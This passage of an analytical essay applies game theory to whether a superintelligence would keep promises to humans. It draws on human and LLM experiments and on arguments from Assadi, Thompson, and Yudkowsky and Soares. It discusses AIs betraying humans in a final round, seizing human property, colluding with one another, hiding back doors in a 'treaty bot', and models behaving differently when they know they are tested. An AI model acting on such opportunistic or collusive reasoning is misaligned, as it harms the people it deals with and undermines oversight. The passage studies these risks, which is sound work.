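A laboratory session is too short to show where the unraveling ends, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round version, cooperation in round 1 could stay above 80 percent even after many games, though it was still slowly falling. In the other three versions, it soon fell below 10 percent.

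For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues recruited people online to play 20 ten-round games a day for 20 weekdays, with random anonymous partners. The 94 people who finished played about 375 games each. For the first week, players defected in earlier and earlier rounds, as in the shorter experiments, but after about day 7 the timing stopped shifting.

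The unraveling stopped because many people never joined in. From day 7 on, 36 of the 94 kept cooperating through round 10, as long as their partner did, in at least 80 percent of their games. They earned less than the others every day from day 2 on, and most said afterward that they had deliberately resisted defecting first. The other 58 gradually shifted to defecting from round 10, 9, 8 or 7 onward.

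The payoffs help explain how a group that cooperates to the end can protect cooperation among everyone else. Two cooperators got 5 points each, two defectors 3 each, a lone defector 7 and the victim 1. A player who plans to defect in round 10 could start in round 9 instead. This gains 2 points if the partner would have defected in round 9 or 10 anyway, but loses 2 if the partner would have cooperated to the end, because the partner now retaliates in round 10. With about 40 percent of people cooperating to the end and the rest spread over several rounds, starting earlier no longer raises a player's average score. It still would have if the rest had all planned to defect in the same round, so 40 percent isn't always enough.

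These 36 people are the closest human equivalent to the keeper in the promise game, since they cooperated in a last round when nobody could reward them for it. But they gave up very little. Participants earned an average of $4.47 for a day's 200 rounds, so the 2 extra points for defecting in round 10 were worth about a cent. The 40 percent figure also describes people recruited online, not the chance that an AI would be a keeper.

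### Random endings and extra faith in borrowers

If people defect because they know which round is last, they should cooperate more when the ending is random. Pedro Dal Bó tested this in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) by comparing games of fixed length with games that had a constant chance of ending after each round. People cooperated more in the games with random endings than in fixed games of the same expected length. According to figures compiled by Embrey and colleagues, experienced players in the fixed two-round games cooperated in 13 or 14 percent of first rounds, depending on the payoffs. In the fixed four-round games, they cooperated in 32 to 34 percent of first rounds but only 8 to 12 percent of last rounds.

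Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace found a weaker effect in 2012. They compared a known end, an unknown end and two random endings in longer games, and average cooperation didn't differ significantly between them. The type of ending mainly affected what people did near the close of the game. Practice is one likely reason for the difference from Dal Bó's results, because his participants played many short games and could learn what a known end does to their partners, while Normann and Wallace's played one long game. Humans dealing with a superintelligence would be more like the second group, since that relationship would end only once. They might therefore keep cooperating longer than they would if they reasoned by backward induction, even if the AI didn't deserve it.

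Camerer and Weigelt's eight-round lending game, published in 1988, tested the reputation model more directly. Lenders took turns dealing with the same borrower and knew the odds that a borrower would prefer to repay. With experience, players roughly followed the predicted pattern, with more defaults toward the end. But to fit the data, Camerer and Weigelt had to assume that lenders, on top of the stated odds, saw a 17 percent chance that a borrower who would gain by defaulting would repay anyway. They called this a "homemade" prior because the players had brought it to the experiment themselves.

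A belief like that would matter a lot in the promise game. Suppose humans have good reason to think there is a 1 percent chance that the AI is a keeper, but also assume a 17 percent chance that an opportunist would keep its word out of decency. They would then act as if p were about 18 percent, and with b = L, the danger zone would shrink from seven rounds to three. Lenders presumably learned this trust from dealing with other people, some of whom do repay when they don't have to. If humans extended it to an AI that didn't deserve it, they would rely on the AI in the last few rounds at worse odds than they thought.

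### Language models that know round 10 is the last

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven companies. The part on endings covers 7,668 ten-round sequences from ten kinds of cooperation game, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and several games about sharing a common resource. The prompt gave the payoffs, the full history and the number of rounds, and labeled the choices with neutral letters. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

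| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 90% | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of its 61 games in round 9 and in none of them in round 10. Affonso compares this with the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which an ordinary player imitates a cooperative one until near the end. A simpler explanation is that the model did what a good reasoner would do against an opponent that doesn't anticipate the last round. It played only against scripted opponents, many of which rewarded cooperation and punished defection. Against tit-for-tat in the standard prisoner's dilemma, cooperating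 nine times and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout.

A perfectly reasoning AI would likewise keep every promise except the last if it bargained with humans who never do the backward induction. The scripts couldn't learn to defect pre-emptively in round 9, so this part of the experiment couldn't show whether cooperation would unravel further between two such models.

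The Claude models look very different, but the 57 percent for Opus 4.6 is hard to interpret because some of the scripts defected whatever the model did. Across all rounds, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected, so much of the drop from 100 percent is probably retaliation. The published figures for round 10 don't separate cooperative opponents from hostile ones, so it is unclear how often the model would betray a cooperative partner at the end. It clearly didn't treat the last round as a signal to defect. Affonso suggests that training may have made it value cooperation for its own sake, or that it may simply not have been inclined to apply backward induction.

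Average behavior was a poor guide to the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had similar overall cooperation rates, at 69 and 71.5 percent, and Sonnet was slightly more cooperative in round 9. But in round 10, Sonnet cooperated in about a third of its games, compared with more than half for Opus. The first nine rounds gave no reason to expect this gap. The next version of Sonnet cooperated in 59 percent of its last rounds, so an update can also change how a model behaves in the last round.

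Cooperation doesn't rise or fall steadily as models become more capable. Among OpenAI's small models, overall cooperation fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3. Affonso found that which company made a model explained more of the variation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and these companies have since released stronger ones. Because the trends are so erratic, we can infer little from the results about how their successors would behave. The strongest models also played each scripted opponent only once in each game, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

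### Fifteen rounds with the length hidden

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), seven models played 400 prisoner's dilemmas against each other or copies of themselves. Every game lasted 15 rounds, and the models could send each other messages, including promises. Cooperation stayed high throughout, at 94.5 percent of valid answers in the first two rounds, 89.4 percent in rounds 9 and 10, and 89.5 percent from round 11 to the end.

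The first version of Pechon-Elkins and Chun's paper compared this cooperation with the backward-induction prediction of defection in every round, which made the models look like exceptions to the theory. They withdrew the comparison after checking the original transcripts. The prompts gave the number of the current round but not how many would follow. The models had no reason to treat round 15 as the last, so the induction had no last round to start from. The first version had also wrongly described the length as a random number between 7 and 15, with the upper limit known to the players. A known upper limit would have given the induction a starting point.

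The audit also found that the software wrongly recorded empty answers as defections. The experiment limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the units of text that a model produces, and some models used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 decisions by one model, Kimi K2. With those false defections included, cooperation seemed to decline to 76 percent as the game went on, which a reader could easily have mistaken for unraveling.

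The contrast between these steady rates and the sudden drop in Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation can't establish that hiding the date prevents betrayal, because the two experiments also differed in their models, opponents and use of messages. A fair test would change only what the models are told about the end.

### The same 36 rounds with and without an end

Zhu, Lin and colleagues came much closer to such a test in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026). They put nine copies of a model into a group and paired two of them in each round. One could give up 1 point so that the other gained 5. The same pair never met twice, so no agent could return a gift directly. After each round, the recipient posted a message about the giver that everyone could read later. An agent that refused to give might therefore get nothing from others in future rounds.

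In one version, the agents knew the game would last exactly 36 rounds. In the other, the prompt described a game that would continue indefinitely, although the experimenters also stopped it after 36 rounds. The table shows how often agents gave when they could gossip.

| Model | Known end | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 2% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
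| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 54% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 96% | 99% |

The first four are what Zhu and colleagues call reasoning models, and they behaved almost exactly as game theory predicts. With a known end, they gave almost nothing at any point, whereas experienced people cooperate for a while and then defect near the end. In the open-ended version, cooperation can be an equilibrium as long as players value the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one, and most of these agents' decisions were to give. Without gossip, they never gave in that version either, because they would have lost nothing by refusing.

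GPT-4o Mini nearly always gave, even when the end was known. It also gave in more than a third of cases in the open-ended game without gossip, where generosity brought no return. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in strategic reasoning. If they are right, the model's giving may not reflect a kinder disposition, and the cooperation could disappear as models improve.

The experiment is better evidence that these models can act on knowledge of a last round than that they are inclined to. The prompt told every agent to care only about its own total payoff and to be rational and far-sighted, and an optional section explained how to solve a finite game by backward induction. The agents acted opportunistically because they were told to. Even so, changing the description of the ending was enough to move one group of identical agents from all refusing to give to all giving.

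### Two points and everything humans own

None of these players could gain much by betraying their partner in the last round. A final betrayal was worth about a cent in the experiment by Mao and colleagues, and roughly 4 to 16 cents in the one by Embrey and colleagues. The language models played for points they couldn't spend. The victims also had little to lose. In the standard prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, a player who cooperated with a willing partner for nine rounds and was betrayed in round 10 still finished with 27 points, compared with 30 if the partner had cooperated to the end.

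A superintelligence might be choosing between a modest payment and control of everything humans own. In none of the experiments described here did a prize grow to hundreds of times the value of a round, and no player could take what the other had already earned. People may be willing to give up a cent to be fair, but not a fortune. We can therefore learn something from these results about the small gain g, but almost nothing about the prize G.

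Language models' choices are also hard to interpret. Claude models wrote about "fairness" and "mutual benefit" two to three times as often as models from other companies. The Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation through round 9 and about defection in round 10. This language might reflect lasting motives or a habit learned from training texts, which contain many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that wording alone can greatly change a model's behavior. In a bluffing game, GPT-4o Mini bluffed in 8 percent of the cases they measured under one description of the rules and in 65 to 67 percent under two others, although the payoffs were the same. Claude Haiku bluffed about 59 percent of the time under all three. Affonso had planned to try different cover stories but didn't run those tests on a large scale.

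A ten-round prisoner's dilemma also looks like a test, and at least one recent model cheats less when it knows that it is in a benchmark. So cooperation in round 10 is little reassurance about a real last round. Defection in round 10 isn't proof of bad character either, because a model that defects in a game may still keep its promises. Gemini 3 Pro had made no promise to the scripts it defected against, and taking the larger payoff may have seemed the point of the game.

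A more useful experiment would have a model make an explicit promise, tell it which round is the last, and then raise the reward for breaking the promise until it does so. If the model kept its promises only when the reward for breaking them was 2 points, it would be useful for humans to learn that before the stakes became real. If it kept them at every reward the experimenters could offer, it might reliably keep its promises, or it might have recognized that none of the rewards was real.

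## Can other parties or advance payment replace the missing future?

After its last round with humans, when they have nothing left to sell, an AI may go on trading with other AIs for a very long time. If those AIs would avoid a partner that had cheated humans, it could lose more than it gained by betraying humans in that round. A bargain might also hold without future dealings if the AI delivers its side first or if humans can check in advance what it will do.

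### A country that banks its loan payment

Economists have studied the first idea in the case of governments that borrow abroad. Foreign lenders can rarely seize much from a government that stops paying, and the traditional explanation for repayment is that governments want to borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff (1988) showed in *Sovereign Debt* that this explanation can fail even for a country that will never reach a last round.

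Suppose a country has good and bad harvests in alternate years. It borrows 10 in each bad year and repays 11 in the next good year. One good year it refuses to pay, spends 1 of the 11, and deposits the other 10 in a foreign bank, also at 10 percent interest. In the next bad year it withdraws 11, where it would otherwise have borrowed 10. By repeating this, it is 1 better off every year and never needs another loan. Lenders can foresee this, so they don't lend to it. The proof also covers unpredictable harvests, because the country can buy insurance by paying in advance.

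An AI that had lost humans' trust could do the same. The promise game assumes that losing trust means losing all of v, but humans wouldn't need to trust the AI if it paid first. If paying in advance still brought the AI 3 a round, compared with 4 on trust, a breach would reduce its gains by only 1 a round. With g at 2 and no last round, it would keep its promises only if δ were at least two thirds, instead of one third.

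If lenders can punish a default directly, a borrower can sustain some debt, but no more than the punishment would cost. Bulow and Rogoff apply the same limit to wider damage to a country's reputation. For example, if a default would set off a trade war, the country can borrow only as much as the trade war would cost it.

Kehoe and Cole (1996), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships*, considered this wider damage and noted that the original result assumes a single debt relationship. In their model, the government also needs trust in other dealings, and others think it might be a type that always honors its commitments. A default would show all of them that it isn't. Reputation can then support debt even though the government could save abroad and every relationship ends at a known date.

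### The humans' last round, but not the AI's

Doubt about the AI's motives can work the same way in the promise game. With b = L = 1 and p at 1 percent, an opportunist is certain to keep its promise if at least seven more rounds will follow. It will therefore keep even its last promise to humans if it will go on to deal with other AIs on similar terms for seven rounds, and they judge it by how it treated humans. The risk of a broken promise then moves to the end of trade among AIs. For the AI to pass up a gain of 1,000, about 250 further rounds would have to follow, and those could also be with other AIs.

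More generally, let R be the value of the AI's future dealings with other AIs, and s the share of that value it would lose by betraying humans. It keeps its last promise if

sR ≥ G.

If R is 10,000 and G is 1,000, losing a tenth of its other business would be enough to deter it. But s could easily be close to zero. The other AIs might never find out, or they might have taken part in the betrayal and shared the proceeds. They might also know and keep trading because they would lose a useful partner by leaving.

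The last possibility is less of a problem than it seems. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) finds that expelling members who defect can support cooperation in a group even over a finite number of rounds. This can work even though expelling anyone also hurts the remaining members, who would prefer a larger group.

A shared reputation can even give a weak party unusual bargaining power. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) considers someone who negotiates with several parties at once and wants to seem unyielding to all of them. A government in debt that concedes to one group of creditors reveals to the others that it might give in. Small creditors who hold out can get very good terms because the government has more at stake elsewhere. By analogy, humans could benefit from promises they can't enforce, provided the AI would lose other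 AIs' trust by being dishonest with humans.

### AIs that expect to be next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs would have good reason to protect humans' property even after human work had become worthless. Assadi works for Mechanize, the automation company whose founders predicted a collapse in wages. Like Salib and Goldstein, he wants AIs to be able to earn wages and own property, but his argument doesn't require AIs to want human labor, and humans could live entirely on what they own.

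His main example is Alaska, where property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution, take all of it and easily win any war that followed. He thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he said that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent when the Bolsheviks confiscated most of Russia's land and factories after 1917. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't account for all the damage.

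Filan objected that property rights are valuable because those who do useful work need them, so if humans produced nothing, AIs could take their property without discouraging anyone useful. Assadi replied that useful AIs would still have to worry about their own future. The weakest AIs may work for a living today, Assadi argued, but newer AIs will eventually make them obsolete too, and they will then live on savings, just like the humans. A rule that "he who does not work, neither shall he eat" would therefore be dangerous for them.

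Identical AIs would expect to lose by seizing humans' property if doing so raised their risk of later losing everything by more than the share of all property that humans own. Suppose humans own 10 percent of everything and ten identical AIs own 9 percent each. If the AIs seize the humans' share and split it, each has 10 percent, but an added 10 percent risk of losing everything brings each one's expected holding back down to 9. To deter the AIs, the added risk must exceed 50 percent if humans own half of everything, but only 1 percent if humans own 1 percent. Assadi expects AIs to own most property eventually, which would make the temptation smaller. Any fall in production after the seizure would reduce it further.

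### Who pays the last pension?

Economists have studied similar arrangements among people. Every worker retires, so every worker has a last round, but an organization can keep going. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argues that this gives workers more reason to cooperate than they would have in a single encounter. yyasuda (2005) describes a society in which everyone accepts that people will act selfishly in the last three periods of their lives. If a young person acts selfishly, the agreement ends for good, so the young cooperate.

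For example, imagine an organization of five AIs. Each stays for five rounds, and in every round the oldest leaves and a new one joins. Working costs an AI 3 and brings each of the five members 1. The four youngest work and the oldest doesn't, so each worker gets 4 − 3 = 1 and the oldest gets 4. If one of the four refuses to work, nobody works again. An AI in its fourth round can earn 1 now and 4 in its last round by working, for a total of 5. If it refuses, it gets 3 now and nothing later. It therefore works, and younger members have even more to lose. (Cremer finds that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks.)

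Humans could be the first retirees in such an arrangement. AIs would respect humans' property because each AI would hope for the same treatment from its successors. But Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves that overlapping generations can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome if they live and overlap for long enough. So the theory seems to allow an arrangement that protects only retired AIs just as well as it allows one that also protects humans.

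That second arrangement may be the greatest weakness in Assadi's argument. Even an AI that might become obsolete can be sure it will never be human, so if all AIs agreed that only humans could lose their property, none would need to fear being next. Assadi doubts that AIs would draw the line there. He points out that most ways of dividing the world into two groups don't lead to war, and that future alliances might include both humans and AIs. He also thinks humans would make the line between themselves and AIs more obvious by denying AIs rights. His view is plausible if humans and AIs have worked together for a long time, but it is a guess about which line AIs will notice, and game theory can't settle it.

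The argument also has a last-round problem. Suppose everyone knows that C will be the last generation of AIs. Nothing will ever make C obsolete, so it can safely take the property of humans, A and B. B can foresee this. If it will lose everything to C however it treats humans, it gains nothing by setting a good example, so it might as well take from humans and A first. A can foresee that in turn, so it has the same reason to seize the humans' property.

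As in the promise game, this requires common knowledge of which generation is last. Filan suggested that AI progress might eventually run out, and Assadi replied that changes in fashion or in the best way to run a company could still make an AI obsolete. That would leave it uncertain which generation is last, though a change in fashion seems a much weaker threat than a smarter successor.

### An AI that nobody will overtake

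Assadi has a separate argument for AIs that will never become obsolete, which might still employ weaker AIs or trade with them. If the weaker AIs saw humans lose everything, they might go on strike or demand higher pay for the risk. Suppose the humans' property yields 10 a year and the weaker AIs produce 40. If fear cut the weaker AIs' output by more than a quarter and the strongest AIs bore the whole loss, they would do better to leave humans alone.

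Filan asked why the strongest AIs wouldn't kill the weaker ones as well and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answered that computers are much easier to destroy than land, so weaker AIs facing death could wreck the machines the attackers wanted. He also thought some simple jobs would always suit small, cheap models, so the strongest AIs would soon have to build replacements. But they might be able to build replacements that had no interest in owning property, so a strike protects humans only while the strongest AIs depend on workers who can identify with humans.

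Even if no AI would gain by seizing human property, one might try it anyway. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of trying, and that one attempt would give the others less reason to hold back. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 200 AIs tries is about 63 percent. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system they all relied on.

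His case fails if one AI, or one tightly coordinated group, quickly becomes able to do everything for itself, because it would then have no peers to impress or workers to lose. In his essay, last edited in January 2026, Assadi gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI will improve its own software in an explosive feedback loop. He told Filan that the risk of an outcome like human extinction or slavery would be roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. These are personal estimates, and people who expect faster progress will find his argument much less reassuring.

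### Who was watching when the treaties broke?

Even AIs that need one another's trust may not care how one of them treats humans. An AI that cheats someone powerless might still keep its word to an equal who can retaliate or detect a lie.

How much a superintelligence's peers would learn from a broken promise depends on what kinds of AI they think exist. In both rows of the table, they start out 80 percent confident that it would keep a promise to an equal, and then they see it betray humans.

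| Keeps promises to everyone | Keeps promises only to equals | Keeps promises to nobody | Peers' confidence after the betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 75% |

The betrayal rules out the first kind of AI. In the top row, this removes most of the AIs that would have been honest with their peers. In the bottom row, most AIs that are honest with peers would have cheated humans anyway, so the peers learn little from the betrayal. If peers trade only when they are at least 70 percent confident that the AI will be honest with them, it loses their business in the top row but keeps it in the bottom row.

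Yudkowsky and Soares think European colonial powers were in a position like the second one. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, they argue that breaking treaties with Native Americans did too little damage to those powers' reputations to deter them. Other governments already didn't fully trust them, and colonial leaders may have felt little guilt about betraying foreigners who could no longer threaten them. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar example from India, where the East India Company backed an army commander, Mir Jafar, to become ruler of Bengal and soon effectively ruled it itself.

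They also concede that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements, and that some of the tribes involved still exist. These cases, and those of the rulers who rewarded foreign allies generously, show that the powerful sometimes keep promises they could break, but not whether they do so from honor, habit or some remaining advantage.

Assadi uses the history of the Cherokees to argue that breaking treaties could be a mistake even for the stronger side. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to give up hunting for modern farming, which he thought would leave them needing far less land, so that the United States could take the rest. The Cherokees adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one. But settlers kept invading their land, and Andrew Jackson's administration stripped them of it and sent them west. According to Assadi, other tribes then found it much harder to take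 American offers seriously, which made later wars worse and more costly.

If he is right, the betrayal did have an audience, but it was other tribes who could expect the same treatment. Assadi gives no example of a European power that refused to deal with the United States because of the betrayal. This fits the rest of his argument, in which the weaker AIs worry about being next. An AI that betrayed humans would have much less to fear if only its equals were watching.

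Jefferson's policy is also a discouraging model for humans. Assadi describes it as a partly forced sale that would have left tribes with perhaps a tenth of their land. He considers the policy economically rational but doesn't claim it was just. AIs could respect the general idea of property and still leave humans with much less than they had.

He points out that total confiscation has been rare even after conquests. Members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. However, he told Filan that the Spanish gave the Aztec royals this status partly because it made Mexico easier to govern. Those families still had something to offer their conquerors, so their survival is weak evidence about how people with nothing to offer would fare. His clearest case of near-total destruction is Tasmania, where European settlers wiped out most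 of a population whose technology was much simpler. He attributes this to the huge gap in capability and the lack of a shared legal system, and hopes AIs will develop within the human legal system.

Filan objected that if the strong spare the weak to set a good example, people who worry about powerful AI should have stopped killing pigs. They may be more likely than the general population to be vegetarian, but Filan thought most were not. Assadi replied that few people have had reason to think about how future AIs will treat them, and that animals don't follow a rule against killing either. These differences are real, but the people Filan had in mind do expect that something stronger may come along, and most of them still don't spare creatures they see as very different from themselves.

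### Rivals who would steal less

Other AIs could also protect humans by competing for them. Thompson considers an AI that no human government can punish but that has equally strong rivals nearby. If the AI steals everything humans produce, they move part of their production to a rival that takes less. It can avoid this by "skimming", which means taking only part of what they produce each round and leaving them enough that they stay.

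Let S be what the AI gets by stealing everything in one round, T what it gets each round by skimming, and s what it gets each round after humans have moved. (This s is a payoff, unlike the share s used earlier.) Stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ) in total, and skimming is worth T/(1 − δ). The AI skims if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, it skims as long as δ is at least one half.

Thompson's expectation that an AI with no rivals would tax humans rather than ruin them depends on the same condition. If the AI took everything, humans would have no reason to produce much more. He adds that an AI that owned humans would have a similar reason to provide food, health care and education, but only as far as these increased what it could take from them.

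This result holds only if the AI is patient. Some safety researchers suggest building AIs that care only about the near future, hoping this will make them less likely to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a shortsighted AI would have more reason to steal everything at once.

Rivals and taxes protect humans only while humans produce something of value. Suppose the value of what humans make falls by 90%, while the AI can still get 10 by seizing everything they own. T drops to 0.6 and s to 0.2, so the AI refrains from seizing only if δ is at least 0.96. When human production is worth nothing to the AI, T and s are both zero, and no δ below 1 is high enough. At that point, a rival also has no reason to take in humans who leave.

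### Zinc that nobody has mined yet

Thompson's last model is the most relevant to a final round, because the AI meets humans only once. It wants zinc, and humans can mine either a large surplus or just enough for themselves. The AI can steal any zinc humans have mined, but it would have to mine the rest itself.

He ranks the AI's payoffs, from best to worst, as stealing a large surplus (S), trading (E), leaving humans alone (I), and stealing from people who have almost nothing (s). The numbers in the table are invented but follow his rankings for both sides. β is the AI's discount factor for the time between paying and receiving the zinc.

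| What humans mine at first | What the AI does | AI gets | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large surplus | Steals it | 10 | −6 |
| Large surplus | Buys it | 6 | 5 |
| Large surplus | Leaves them alone | 3 | 4 |
| Just enough to live on | Steals it | 1 | −1 |
| Just enough to live on | Leaves them alone | 3 | 1 |
| Just enough to live on | Pays in advance for more | 6β | 5 |

If humans mine a surplus, the AI steals it, because 10 is more than 6. They foresee this and mine only what they need. The AI can then steal 1, get 3 by leaving them alone, or pay now and receive zinc worth 6 later. It pays in advance if 6β is at least 3, so β must be at least one half. In general, the condition is

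β ≥ I/E.

After the AI has paid, humans deliver the zinc, because it would otherwise take whatever it could from them to recover the debt.

If the AI pays in advance, it has to trust humans to deliver, but it can easily punish them if they don't. This reverses the promise game, in which humans rely on an AI they can't punish. Neither side needs a future round, so this kind of trade can continue until the last day humans have something to sell. Humans have already been paid when the relationship ends, so the backward induction has no final betrayal to start from.

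Advance payment protects the humans only if the AI can't take the payment back. A person who has already received a cure can keep the benefit, but the AI could take back land or money after the zinc arrived. This problem doesn't arise in Thompson's game because the game ends when the zinc is delivered.

It also leaves existing property unprotected. Thompson assumes that stealing from people who live at subsistence isn't worth the AI's trouble, so s is less than I. That assumption wouldn't hold for people who owned valuable land, power stations or chips, which the AI could take without waiting for anyone to produce them. Humans must also be able to refuse to work, since they couldn't withhold anything if the AI could force them to mine.

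A superintelligence can give humans some of what they want in advance, such as a cancer drug, but it can't refrain in advance from attacking them for a thousand years. It could give them defenses today, but humans would have to know that the defenses worked against the AI that built them.

Advance payment stops when the AI no longer wants the goods. Suppose leaving humans alone is always worth 3 to the AI, while the value of trading with them falls.

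| Value of trade to the AI (E) | Lowest β at which it pays in advance |
|---|---|
| 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |
| 3.2 | 94% |
| 3.03 | 99% |
| 3 or less | It never pays |

Once E is down to 3, the AI has no reason to pay, however patient it is. In Thompson's model it then ignores humans, who survive on what they produce for themselves. That assumes they aren't in its way. If the land they live on were worth 5 to the AI, it would leave the land to them only while it expected at least 5 from trade, and would take it once E fell below 5.

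Thompson suggests that humans could bribe an AI that didn't need their goods but was harming them by accident, for example through pollution. The greater the harm, the more humans would be willing to offer. But a bribe works only if the AI wants it, and a fully self-sufficient AI may want nothing that humans have, however much they are willing to give.

### Programs that can read each other

An AI might instead bind itself while it still needs humans. Thompson points out that rulers have sometimes limited their own power to encourage people to invest, and that a strong AI might accept a fixed cap on its share of human output for the same reason. Without someone to enforce the cap, though, the AI would have no reason to keep to it once human output stopped mattering. Humans would need to know beforehand that the AI would keep to the cap anyway.

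Agents that can read each other's reasoning might cooperate even without expecting to meet again. In 2014, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, studied programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once and can see each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots cooperate, even if written in different programming languages.

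Given enough time to search for proofs, both programs cooperate. This may look circular, since each program's choice depends on the other's, but a proof that both cooperate does exist. Let C be the statement that both cooperate. If C is provable, each program can prove that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and C is true. The programs' own rules of proof are strong enough to establish this "if". Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, says that a system able to prove "if C is provable, then C is true" can also prove C. The programs can therefore prove C, and both will find a proof if they search long enough.

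FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because it can't prove that the program will cooperate. It therefore doesn't need a later round to punish cheating. For agents like this, the last-round problem disappears, because if one side were going to cheat, the other would defect in the same round.

The same research produced PrudentBot, a program that cooperates with programs that check it in this way but defects against some that would cooperate regardless. Humans who trusted an AI without being able to check it would be in the second group. Like the dealer who is honest only with mechanics, the AI might keep its promises to other superintelligences and break those it made to humans.

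The main obstacle is humans' limited ability to check AIs, since they would have to check both the current AI and the superintelligence it becomes. A computer-checked proof wouldn't be enough unless it proved the right thing. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they know of no provable theorem about an AI acting in an unknown environment that would mean the AI was good for everyone. Humans could ask another AI to check, but they would then have to trust its report.

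Two superintelligences that couldn't read each other completely could perhaps instead build a third one together, watch each other's work, and hand over power to it in small steps until it could enforce their agreement. Assadi calls this third system a "treaty bot". He warns that one side could hide a back door in it, and that a less capable side might not be able to inspect it properly. Humans could have this problem in a treaty with a superintelligence, because they would be the less capable side.

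Assadi also doubts that AIs could verify each other very well, because neural networks are hard to understand even for the systems that run on them. Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic about what superintelligences could do. This disagreement matters to humans even if they can never use the method themselves. If AIs could verify each other's intentions, they could agree to seize everything humans own and prove to one another that they would stop there, so none would have to fear being next. If they couldn't, they would have to judge one another partly by past conduct, including how each had treated humans.
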